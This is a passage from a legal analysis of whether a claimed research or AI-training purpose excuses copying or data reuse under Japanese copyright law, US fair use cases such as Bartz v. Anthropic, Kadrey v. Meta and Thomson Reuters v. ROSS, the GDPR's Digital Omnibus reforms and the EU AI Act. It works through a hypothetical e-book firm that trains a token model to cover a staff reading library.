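The rule on coexisting purposes depends on courts adopting it. The Cultural Council states that its guidance is not legally binding and that interpretation is up to the courts. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the government wanted to reduce uncertainty "without waiting for court precedents to accumulate". Ota and Sasaki's December 2025 review discusses several American judgments on AI training but no Japanese ruling on Article 30-4.

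Meiji University's *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* (2024), a comment on the draft, argued that the subcommittee had gone too far into hypothetical disputes. It criticised the idea that a court could infer future database sales from measures that block crawlers, and said judges should develop such rules from actual cases. That criticism is fair for the database example, which depends on many assumptions. It is less persuasive for mixed purposes, because Article 30-4 itself requires that there be no enjoyment purpose, and the subcommittee mostly applied those words as written.

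The later checklist doesn't settle the matter either. It creates neither duties nor a safe harbour, according to Mondaq's *Japanese Government Published Checklist and Guidance Related to AI and Copyrights*. A developer could therefore follow all of its advice and still lose in court.

### The e-books in Japan

In variant A, the e-book firm has lawful access to the books but plans to let its staff read them. If a court follows the subcommittee, Article 30-4 doesn't cover those copies, even if the firm also uses them for training. The publishers need evidence that the firm meant its staff to read the books, such as a reading interface, employee accounts, or an announcement that the library was open, but they don't have to show that the model was useless.

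If the firm made a separate set of copies only for training, that set might be exempt, but the firm would still have to justify copying so many novels. The Cultural Council accepts that copying a large number of works doesn't by itself exceed what is necessary, because deep learning needs a lot of data. That argument fits a large language model better than a small genre classifier, which might work well with a few thousand novels, and the firm would then have to explain why it needed the other 990,000 or so.

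The firm could instead say that it copied the books only for training and thought of the library later. Under Article 49, in Japanese Law Translation's text, anyone who uses a copy made under Article 30-4 to exploit the work for enjoyment counts as having reproduced it. The publishers can therefore base their claim on what the firm did with the books, even if they can't prove what it intended at the start. The rule would probably also stop the firm if a court adopted Echi's view that copying for data analysis always qualifies.

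Article 49 may have a gap. It applies to someone who "exploits" the work, and the subcommittee notes that merely reading or viewing a work isn't an act that copyright controls. The firm could argue that an employee who reads a file already on the server hasn't exploited it. Opening the file may create temporary copies, but Article 47-4 permits incidental copies that let a computer run smoothly. This defence looks weak, because Article 47-4 has its own proviso against unreasonable harm and the library replaces purchases. It would be weaker if employees saved whole books to their tablets. Even so, publishers would be safer proving that the firm planned the reading from the beginning.

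That could be difficult if the firm is careful about what it writes down. Japan has no equivalent of broad American pre-trial discovery, so publishers may have to rely on a former employee or on documents the court orders the firm to produce. But the plan is hard to hide completely because a reading library is useful only if staff know about it, and publishers who discover the library have probably already met someone who can describe how staff used it.

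Once the publishers can prove the reading, the firm's chance of success in Japan is probably well below 34%, the point at which copying became cheaper than a licence in the earlier example. A firm that had already copied the books needed a far lower chance to make training a token model worthwhile. Echi's minority view and the possible gap in Article 49 may together give it that chance, so it might still train one. A clear judgment from Japan's Supreme Court adopting the subcommittee's rule would remove most of the incentive to do so.

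In variant C, the firm funds a non-profit to collect the books, but this does not improve the firm's position. If the non-profit knows that the firm's staff will read the books, it is copying to cause others to enjoy the works, so its own exemption fails. If it honestly believes that the firm wants the books for training, it may be protected, but Article 49 can still apply to the firm.

In variant B, the books come from a shadow library. The firm loses for the same reason as in variant A, because its staff read them. If its staff stopped reading the books and the firm only trained a model, it might be allowed to keep using the pirated copies for training. In the EU, on Szpunar's interpretation, the firm would still lose because of where the books came from.

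A more careful firm could replace the reading library with a chatbot that answers questions about the books without reproducing their expression. On the subcommittee's reading, Article 30-4 could cover the copies made for the chatbot, in which case the publishers would have to rely on the proviso. The chatbot wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to read a novel, but it might satisfy someone who would otherwise have bought a reference book to look up a few facts. On a similar question about AI imitations of an artist's style, most of the subcommittee thought that lost demand doesn't count as unreasonable harm if the output shares only ideas with the originals. According to Ueno, this was the only point on which the subcommittee recorded disagreement among its members in the main text instead of a footnote.

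## Does a training purpose excuse copying in the United States?

A training purpose can excuse copying in the United States. Two federal judges held in June 2025 that companies had made fair use of books by training language models on them. But the judges disagreed about whether the training also excused the copies the companies made when they collected the books, which is the kind of copying the e-book firm needs to excuse.

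### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act requires courts to consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the copier used; and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Courts weigh the factors together, and the copier has to prove the defence.

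Section 107 mentions research as an example of a purpose for which copying can be fair, but real research isn't enough by itself. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, decided in 1992 and upheld on appeal in 1994, scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their personal files. Texaco had paid for the journals in its central library, and its scientists did use articles in research, but it lost because the copies at their desks served the same purpose as the ones in the library. The appeals court said that saving space might have made the first fair-use factor favor Texaco if that had been the dominant purpose. A dominant-purpose test is more favorable to copiers than the Japanese subcommittee's rule, under which any purpose of enjoyment ends the exemption.

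Under the first fair use factor, courts mainly ask whether a use is transformative, that is, whether it has a further purpose or a different character and doesn't just replace the original. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court told them to judge this by what the user did with the work, not what the user intended. A false label therefore doesn't help the firm once the court knows the facts. A token model is harder to dismiss because the firm did train it. The result depends on whether the court judges each copy by its own use or by the final purpose of all the copies.

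### Anthropic's research library

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, for copying their books. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from shadow libraries. The downloads included Books3, at least five million copies from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, whose team then bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

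Anthropic put all of this into what its staff called a "research library". Engineers picked parts of it to train particular models, but the company planned to keep everything forever, including books it had decided never to train on.

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one use, training. Alsup found several uses and judged them separately. He held that training was highly transformative and fair. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, but on the narrower ground that each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned, made the book easier to store and search, and never left the company. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was a separate use, and it wasn't fair. Those copies displaced purchases one for one, and Anthropic could have bought the books, as it later did.

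Anthropic itself gave a good description of nominal purposes at oral argument. The company said "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want, because that would destroy academic publishing. Alsup quoted this against Anthropic in the order. Anthropic presumably thought its own case was different because it really did train models, but it had trained on only some of the books in its library.

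If other courts follow this approach, a nominal training use will give a firm very little protection. Training a model would excuse only the copies the firm made for that training, whatever the model's size. The court wouldn't have to decide whether the firm's training purpose was sincere.

Alsup's treatment of missing evidence also favours owners. Anthropic had resisted disclosing which library copies it used for training, and had taken back a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes. Alsup held these gaps against the company because the copier has the burden of proof. The internal messages that did reach the court also hurt its case, especially one about storing everything forever. An e-book firm might respond by writing less down, but it would then have trouble proving what its copies were for.

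Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it, even if they trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. But the decision doesn't rest on that view, because Anthropic had kept the copies. A developer that pirates books, trains on them and then deletes them could still argue that the decision doesn't settle its case.

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, and Anthropic settled in August 2025. It agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay about 1.5 billion dollars, or roughly 3,000 dollars for each of some 480,000 eligible works before lawyers' fees. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and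 describes it as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That description is misleading because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and Anthropic paid for how it got and kept the books.

### Meta's downloads

Two days after Alsup's order, another judge of the same court took a different view of downloading. Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, ruled on a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. Meta had first tried to buy licences and discussed spending up to $100 million on them, but it found that individual authors usually held the AI rights, and only one publisher quoted a price. In October 2022 it downloaded Library Genesis to test whether the books would make good training data. It decided to train on them in spring 2023, after the question had gone up to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.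 Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading and training are different uses, but he held that a court must consider the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose. Since Meta downloaded the books to train its models and the training was transformative, the downloading was transformative too. He also rejected the argument that piracy can't be fair use, reasoning that a court applies the fair use test to find out whether the copying was unlawful.

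A firm with a token model would much prefer Chhabria's approach because it lets a later use justify an earlier copy. The firm would still have to show that training was the ultimate purpose, and if many people were reading the books in its library, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't. Chhabria had no such evidence about Meta, which, as far as the record showed, had downloaded the books for training and related tests. Anthropic had kept books that it would never train on, so a judge could follow Chhabria's reasoning and still reject Anthropic's library.

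The two judges' treatment of evidence may matter more to gaming than their disagreement over doctrine. The authors suing Meta suspected it of downloading extra copies that it never used, but their only evidence was testimony from an employee who didn't know. Chhabria accepted the testimony of two other employees who said they weren't aware of any such copies. He added that fair use doesn't require anyone to make the smallest possible number of copies. This approach is reasonable for a developer with a huge and obvious training programme, but in the e-book firm's case it would leave publishers to prove what the firm did with a million files on its own servers.

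Meta also used some downloads to check whether the pirated collections already contained the books that publishers were offering to license. Chhabria saw no separate infringement in this, because the comparison seemed to involve no further copying and Meta trained on the same files. A developer whose engineers occasionally read a book in the training collection could make a similar argument. The argument gets weaker as the reading becomes more regular, and it doesn't cover a copy that someone saves to a tablet.

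Meta won, but Chhabria thinks many other developers should lose. In his view, market harm matters more than the purpose of the copying, and a model that can generate endless romance novels or gardening books may take sales from the authors whose work it was trained on. Alsup had rejected this theory, called market dilution, comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a model, unlike a schoolchild, lets one person produce countless competing books with very little effort. He seems right about scale, but his argument leaves open how a court would separate the effect of one author's books from that of everything else a model learned.

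The thirteen authors offered almost no evidence of dilution. They relied mainly on lost licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count as harm. A copier who wins on fair use never pays a fee, so counting it would let owners win every case. Alsup likewise held that authors have no right to a market for training licences. The authors also couldn't get Llama to reproduce more than about fifty words of any of their books. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but stressed that the ruling affected only these authors and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

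### Uploading through BitTorrent

Meta had collected the shadow libraries through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. By default, a user's computer also uploads the pieces it has received. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading after a download finished, but apparently not while the download was running. The authors say that Meta left the uploading on because stopping it would have slowed its downloads. Meta replies that even if it uploaded some files, this doesn't show that it uploaded the authors' books.

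Chhabria left the uploading claim undecided in June 2025 because neither side had asked for judgment on it. Meta argued in 2026 that any uploading was part of the same fair use because it happened in the course of getting books for training. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Fourth Amended Complaint April 2026* (2026), the plaintiffs have since added a claim that Meta contributed to infringement by other BitTorrent users. Chhabria let them add it but criticised their lawyers for raising it so late. He doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether the uploading was fair use.

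Meta's argument extends the ultimate-purpose approach beyond the 2025 decision. Meta downloaded books to train on them, but uploading helped strangers get the same books, probably to read. Chhabria had said that using shadow libraries would count against Meta if doing so supported the libraries' unlawful copying, but he found no evidence of this at the time. The uploading might be that evidence. Meta's best reply is that the pieces it uploaded were small and other users would have got the files anyway. But if uploading is fair because it makes downloading faster, it seems a training purpose could excuse almost anything.

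### Training a direct competitor

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence for AI training, even though the training purpose was clearly genuine. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. It hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court judgments. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by its editors. The lower court had found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes were copied.

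In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use wasn't fair, because ROSS aspired to be a direct competitor and used the material for a "highly similar purpose". ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms switched. In response to the argument that ROSS used the headnotes only for training, the court called training an intermediate step and the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

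Considering the final purpose can therefore hurt a copier as well as help one. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, and found the training transformative. The Third Circuit instead considered the product that the training was used to build, and found that it was a substitute for Westlaw. The e-book firm's product is a library of books to read, so considering the final purpose could hurt it too.

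The decision's effect on licensing is less clear. The court's own statement of its holding relies on direct competition and similarity of purpose. That is narrower than the ruling Mills reports, that training is never fair where a market for licences exists or is emerging. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided the case in the lower court, had counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data, and the Third Circuit affirmed the result. Affirming a result doesn't create the rule Mills describes, which would also be circular in the way Chhabria objected to. For now, it seems safer to treat ROSS as a case about copying a rival's work to take its customers.

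Commentators also dispute how far the court's reasoning extends. ROSS's system returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, whose members would benefit if the reasoning spread. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on both fair use and merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger criticism has some force for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it wouldn't help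 anyone who copied novels.

### The Copyright Office's view

The U.S. Copyright Office published its report on AI training in May 2025, before any of these three decisions, and the report doesn't bind courts. The Office's position on the timing of the purpose test is somewhere between Alsup's and Chhabria's. It wants courts to identify each act of copying and to evaluate it in the context of the overall use, because compiling a dataset or training a model is rarely anyone's ultimate purpose.

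When a commercial product later uses a model from non-profit training, much depends on what the model is for. The Office regards training as most transformative when the developer will use the model for research, or in a closed system for a task that doesn't replace the works. It is much less sympathetic to a commercial model that produces competing works, especially if the developer got its data illegally. A company that takes over a university's model and sells its output as stock photography would have trouble relying on the university's purpose.

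The university may know nothing about the company, and the Office doesn't give researchers a simple way to protect themselves against such later uses.

The Copyright Office would count knowing use of pirated sources against the copier, but wouldn't treat it as decisive. Judge Alsup comes close to treating it as decisive, while Judge Chhabria cares mainly about whether the copier helped the pirates. The Office's position is probably the most workable for scholars who study works they can't buy, but it makes it hard for developers to predict how much weight a particular judge will give to the source.

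The Office thinks retrieval is less likely to be transformative than training. A summary of a retrieved news article may replace the article, whereas a list of links sends the user to the publisher. This makes it hard to use a training purpose to excuse a retrieval service. If the e-book firm trained a model and also connected a chatbot to the full text of its books, the Office would examine the chatbot separately.

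The most controversial part of the report is its support for market dilution, which the Office admitted was uncharted territory. Meta and a group of law professors argued in the Kadrey case that only infringing output should count as harm, a position Matthew Sag had also defended in a 2024 article. If they are right, a model that writes original gardening books does no harm that copyright recognises, even if human gardening writers lose their income. Critics of dilution can fairly say that copyright has never protected anyone from competition as such, but here the competitor copied the writers' books in order to compete with them. The dispute matters a great deal to real AI developers but hardly at all to a firm with a reading library, because its copies displace sales of the same books.

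### Breaking digital locks for research

The United States has one rule written specifically for text and data mining, and it covers only the breaking of digital locks. Since 1998 federal law has prohibited breaking the technical measures that control access to a work, such as the encryption on an e-book or a DVD. Someone who breaks a lock can be liable even if the copying that follows would be fair use. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, grants exemptions for particular kinds of work and user. The Librarian granted the exemption for text and data mining in 2021, then renewed and widened it in October 2024.

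The exemption covers films and electronically distributed literary works. The person breaking the lock must be a researcher affiliated with a non-profit institution of higher education, or a student or member of its IT staff acting on the researcher's instructions. They must do it "solely" to carry out text and data mining for scholarly research and teaching. The institution must have lawfully acquired its own copy of each work or have a licence with no time limit, so a subscription that ends when the university stops paying isn't enough.

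Researchers may look at the works only to verify their findings. The institution must use security measures agreed with copyright owners or, without such an agreement, the measures it uses to protect its own highly confidential information. An owner whose work is in the collection can ask what those measures are. Since 2024, researchers at other universities have been able to use the collection for their own mining projects, but only through a secure connection and with authenticated credentials. The exemption excludes literary compilations made specifically for text and data mining, which is similar to the carve-out in the Japanese guidance for databases made for analysis.

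This is probably the hardest of the copyright exemptions to exploit with a nominal use. The word "solely" rules out mixed purposes, which EU law doesn't clearly do. But publishers would rarely have to argue about that word, because the limit on viewing directly bars using the files as a reading library, and the security conditions leave records of who had access. The exemption doesn't restrict who pays for the research, so a company could fund a mining project, but it couldn't receive the unlocked files, since only academic researchers may use them.

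This protection also restricts legitimate research. A literary scholar whose software finds an odd pattern in 5,000 novels may want to read some of them to develop a new question. That goes beyond verifying a finding, so the scholar would need to borrow or buy ordinary copies. Independent researchers and commercial laboratories don't qualify for the exemption, however serious their work. The exemption lifts only the ban on breaking digital locks, so the university still needs fair use to justify the copies it makes afterwards.

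The current exemption runs until October 2027, when the Librarian's next three-yearly decision is due. Supporters must petition to renew it, and anyone who wants wider terms must make a new case for them. Owners have begun to use the ban on breaking locks against AI developers. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included such claims in an October 2026 suit against Anthropic. These claims appeal to owners because a company without an exemption gains little by explaining why it broke the lock.

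### The e-books under fair use

In variant A, the e-book firm obtained its million books lawfully but had no permission to build a shared library. Its position is much like Texaco's, because the firm paid for some access, made extra copies so staff could read more conveniently, and wants to call the result research. The working copies for its genre classifier may well be fair, since sorting books by genre is a different use from reading them and doesn't replace sales. But that helps the firm very little, because the publishers are suing over the library.

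Alsup allowed Anthropic to keep a searchable digital library of the books it had bought, but Anthropic bought paper books and destroyed each one after scanning it, so the number of copies stayed the same. The e-book firm adds a copy every time it puts a file on another device. Alsup also declined to approve copies that engineers made from Anthropic's library for purposes other than training. A firm that wanted a lawful digital library could buy print books and scan each one once, without needing a token model, but it would have to limit further copying and pay for a million books.

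Most commercial e-books also have digital locks. If the firm broke them, it can't use the text-mining exemption, because it isn't a university and wanted the books for reading. Statutory damages for breaking a lock start at 200 dollars per act. If a court counted each e-book as a separate act, breaking the locks on a million e-books would cost the firm at least 200 million dollars, regardless of how the court ruled on fair use.

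In variant B the books come from a shadow library. Alsup would reject the firm's defence for the same reasons he rejected Anthropic's, and Chhabria would probably reject it too, because the ultimate purpose was reading rather than training. If the firm had no readers and only trained a model, the result could depend on which of the two judges heard the case. If it used BitTorrent, it might also be liable for what it uploaded.

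Variant C is less certain because fair use has no fixed definition of a research organisation. A non-profit body that collects books for its own analysis has a reasonable defence. But when the firm copies the collection for its staff, it needs a justification other than the non-profit's research. The firm also can't safely assume that it avoids responsibility by hiring someone else to copy. ROSS didn't contest on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase had done, so the Third Circuit didn't have to decide the point, but publishers would argue that the firm is likewise responsible for a non-profit that worked to its instructions.

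The non-profit may have an advantage on damages. The Copyright Act lets non-profit educational institutions, libraries and archives escape statutory damages for unlawful copying if they reasonably believed that it was fair use. The rule protects librarians who make an honest mistake, but it also lowers the financial risk of doing legally doubtful copying through one of these institutions. It doesn't protect the firm, and an institution that knew its funder wanted a reading library would have trouble showing that its belief was reasonable.

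For the firm, damages change the earlier calculation more than the purpose test does. Owners who registered their copyright in time can claim statutory damages of at least 750 dollars per work in an ordinary case, and up to 150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If all the million books qualified, the minimum would be 750 million dollars. The earlier example used invented prices of 10 million for a licence, 0.1 million for token training and 15 million for a failed claim. If those prices are in dollars and a failed claim costs 750 million instead, a firm that is free to choose would need a chance of success above 98.7% for copying to be cheaper than the licence. With no excuse, copying would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were below about 1.3%.

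Many books wouldn't qualify, because their owners registered late or never. Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies, including duplicates, but only about 480,000 works were eligible for the settlement. If the same proportion (roughly 7%) of the firm's books qualified, the minimum would be about $51 million, and the firm would need a chance of success above 81%.

If a firm has already copied the books and faces a bill of 51 million, spending 100,000 on a token model is worthwhile even if the training defence has only a one in 500 chance of success. If the bill is 750 million, a one in 7,500 chance is enough. American publishers can therefore expect to hear this defence from almost any company they catch with a large library of copied books, even if its lawyers don't believe in it.

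## Does a research label work in data protection and AI safety law?

In data protection law, calling a project research makes it easier to reuse personal data, but the project still needs its own legal basis. In AI safety law, a research label can remove a developer's duties altogether, though usually only until the public can use the model.

### What research unlocks under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people. The organisation has to state its purpose when it collects the data, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. But Article 5 treats research as compatible with any original purpose. Suppose an online bookshop has ten years of purchase records, collected to deliver orders. It normally couldn't use them to build political profiles of its customers, but a study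 of how reading changes with age would automatically count as compatible.

*PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a compliance guide for researchers who study social media, describes other advantages. Researchers may keep data for longer, and may limit people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use if those rights would seriously impair the research. In exchange, they must adopt safeguards such as collecting only what the project needs, so they can't download an entire forum in case some of the posts prove useful.

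The bookshop still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. Universities with a statutory research mandate can often rely on public interest, but companies usually have to rely on "legitimate interests". Under *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". There must be no less intrusive way of serving that interest equally well, and the interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh it. The company should assess and document all this before it starts.

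That timing rule is a problem for anyone who thinks of a research purpose only after a complaint. The e-book firm could explain its purpose for the first time in court, but the bookshop would have to produce an assessment written before the work began. A careful bookshop could write one for a study it doesn't care about, so the assessment is better evidence of when the bookshop recorded its purpose than of whether that purpose was sincere. The research purpose would also cover only the processing necessary for the study. Political profiles aren't necessary for a study of reading and age, so the bookshop would need a separate basis for them, however good the study was.

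The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, cover private organisations that scrape data themselves or contract another party to do it. Who is responsible depends on the facts of each case, so a company that orders a dataset from a research body could share responsibility for the collection from the start.

The weak point is detecting misuse. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June 2026 draft of the member states' position, would let an organisation that reuses data for research skip informing each person if doing so is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The organisation would have to protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. This is sensible for honest researchers with millions of old records,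 but it also means a false research label could make misuse harder to notice.

### The Commission's definition

Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines scientific research in its binding articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR, as a new Article 4(38), in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

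The definition begins with "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". Defining research as any research is circular, and "can also" sets no condition. The work must also "contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways". A shop that runs a standard algorithm on its own customer records for the first time could argue that this applies existing knowledge in a novel way.

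Under the purpose test, the researcher must have "the aim of contributing to the growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing". This concerns intention, and the definition doesn't require publication, so a company could claim the aim and keep the results private. The work must also meet the ethical standards of its research area. That is a serious constraint in medicine, where committees review projects in advance, but probably a light one in commercial data science.

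Under the last sentence of the definition, the research "may also aim to further a commercial interest". The definition has no word like "sole" or "main", so it doesn't limit how large the commercial part can be. A project that was nine-tenths marketing might qualify if the rest was sincerely aimed at general knowledge.

### The Council and the Parliament

Member states dropped the definition from their first draft in February 2026, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The June draft restored it with tighter conditions. The research would have to be autonomous and independent, follow a systematic method consistent with the standards of its field, and produce "verifiable and transparent results". These additions closely follow the advice of the EU's data protection authorities. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the authorities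 supported a single definition but wanted it to be more precise.

The June draft protects against nominal research much better than the Commission's text. A token study rarely has a checkable method, and under the accompanying recital the organisation should justify its claim case by case, based on the objective characteristics of the work. In Germany's LAION case, by contrast, the copyright owner had to prove that a company had captured the research body.

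The draft still leaves room for argument about independence and transparency. Its recital allows companies to commission and conduct research, and to limit publication to protect trade secrets. It's hard to say when an employee who studies what their employer wants is working independently. A company could also describe its results in general terms, withhold the rest as a trade secret, and call this transparent.

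The Council of the EU agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament can begin once the Parliament has a position too. The Parliament still didn't have one by late November, when Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, described the talks as upcoming.

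The two members steering the file through the Parliament, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, disagree on how to define research. They left the Commission's definition largely in place in their joint draft report in June, then tabled rival versions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand's deletes the sentence about commercial interests and confines research to autonomous work in the public interest. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

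Some of those amendments would delete the definition because it allows for lighter obligations. Wyber, writing for Knowledge Rights 21, a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, accepts that the concern is legitimate. But without a definition, regulators and courts would continue to decide case by case what counts as research, which researchers already find uncertain. This seems right, though a loose definition could be worse than none. A regulator who can consider everything about a project may find it easier to reject a false claim of research than one who has to apply the Commission's wording.

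Members also disagree about AI. Several amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can be research if the general conditions are met, while others, from the far left and far right, would exclude this work entirely. Wyber objects that an exclusion would conflict with the Commission's efforts to recruit AI researchers to Europe. The confirming amendments look fairly harmless if the general conditions are strict, since a token model would have to meet them too. Under the Commission's loose conditions, they would encourage developers to use token models to claim research status.

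In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe wants the law to define research by its nature and methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. It asks for the definition to explicitly include basic and exploratory research and reproducibility studies, which repeat earlier work to check the results. A replication doesn't apply existing knowledge in a novel way, so the Commission's wording could leave its status in doubt while covering the shop's marketing experiment.

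The definition also matters to copyright owners, because Wyber expects other EU laws to borrow it and the Commission is already consulting on a harmonised copyright exception for research. If that exception used a loose definition, the Copyright Directive's conditions about profits and corporate influence would matter even more.

### Research aimed at a product

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022, which deals with sharing data held by public bodies and with data that people donate, is much stricter. Under its recital 25, quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?*, also by Wyber, research includes any research-related purpose, whatever the institution's structure or funding, except work by a company "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services".

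Under that recital, a streaming service that studies viewing records to improve its recommendations isn't doing research, though it might be under the Commission's Article 4(38). The recital still depends on the company's aim, but the aim of improving a product leaves evidence, such as a product team's budgets and launch dates. The recital also settles cases where a company has mixed purposes, at least when the product is one of them.

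Such a strict line excludes a great deal of science. A drug company that tests a vaccine is developing a product, but nobody would call the trial a pretence. The line is workable in the Act because the Act applies to fairly narrow kinds of data sharing. Applying it throughout the GDPR would take research advantages away from most of the pharmaceutical industry.

The exclusion may not last. The Digital Omnibus, which would add the new definition, would also repeal the Data Governance Act and move parts of it into another law. Unless legislators carry the recital over, the EU would lose its clearest statement that product development isn't research.

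### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known misuse of a research label involved a Facebook quiz. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used an app described to Facebook users as a research app used by psychologists. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan's company, Global Science Research, obtained information on up to 87 million people. It passed some of the data to the parent group of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, under a commercial contract that also funded the collection.

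Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum the law then allowed. It found that Facebook had let app developers access people's information without clear enough consent, and hadn't done enough to ensure the recipients deleted the data after the misuse came to light in 2015. Facebook paid but admitted no liability. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people, because the app collected their Facebook IDs despite a promise not to collect names or other identifying information.

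Neither decision depended on whether Kogan's work was research. Quiz-takers and a platform accepted the research label, but no court applied an exemption because of it, so the affair is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. It does show how little a label restrains anyone once the data have left the researcher. The buyer had also signed a contract before most of the data were collected, which is the kind of evidence that distinguishes a front from genuine research that companies later exploit.

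The competing definitions would have treated Kogan's project differently. Under the Commission's text, Kogan could have said that the quiz served both psychology and a commercial interest. Under the Council's June draft, he would have faced harder questions about independence from the client and verifiable results. Under the Data Governance Act's recital, the project would probably not have qualified at all, because the client wanted a service to sell to campaigns. None of the three definitions would have counted the political use itself as research.

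### Processing "in the context of AI"

A company that can't plausibly call its AI development research may soon have the easier option of calling it a legitimate interest. The Commission proposed this in a separate GDPR article, then numbered 88c. Member states opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September it was back in a leaked draft as Article 88bis, which the European teachers' unions attacked in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The Council included the article in the position it agreed in October.

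*EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), by Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, says that the text would make it automatically lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI". Schrems warns that Google, Meta and Microsoft could use almost everything they have collected for any project with "some 'AI' component". A nominal use would fit that description, because if the bookshop put a small language model into its profiling software, the whole system would have an AI component.

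noyb probably overstates how automatic the permission is. White reports that the Council added clarifications on the lawful ground and on the need for safeguards, and noyb itself mentions references to the right to object and to the duty to take protective measures, though it points out that these apply anyway. A recital in the Commission's proposal kept every other condition of legitimate interest in place. If that survives, the authorities could still find that customers' interests outweigh the bookshop's.

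The phrase "in the context of" AI is still a poor one, because processing can meet that description without serving any AI purpose. EU copyright law exempts copies made "for the purposes of" mining, which at least requires the copying to serve the mining. Replacing the phrase with a requirement that the processing be necessary for training or testing a particular system would address most of noyb's objection and place very little burden on real developers.

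### The AI Act's two exemptions

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models mainly as products. Article 2(6) exempts those built and put into use specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" excludes mixed purposes, both in building a model and in using it. A model that a university trains and uses only to study protein folding is exempt, but not if the university also meant to sell it to drug companies, even if the research came first.

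Article 2(8) is looser about purpose. It exempts any research, testing or development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, so a company that is openly building a commercial chatbot qualifies. The exemption doesn't need a strict purpose test because it ends at that point. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, to stop developers from trying out a risky system on the public and describing that as development.

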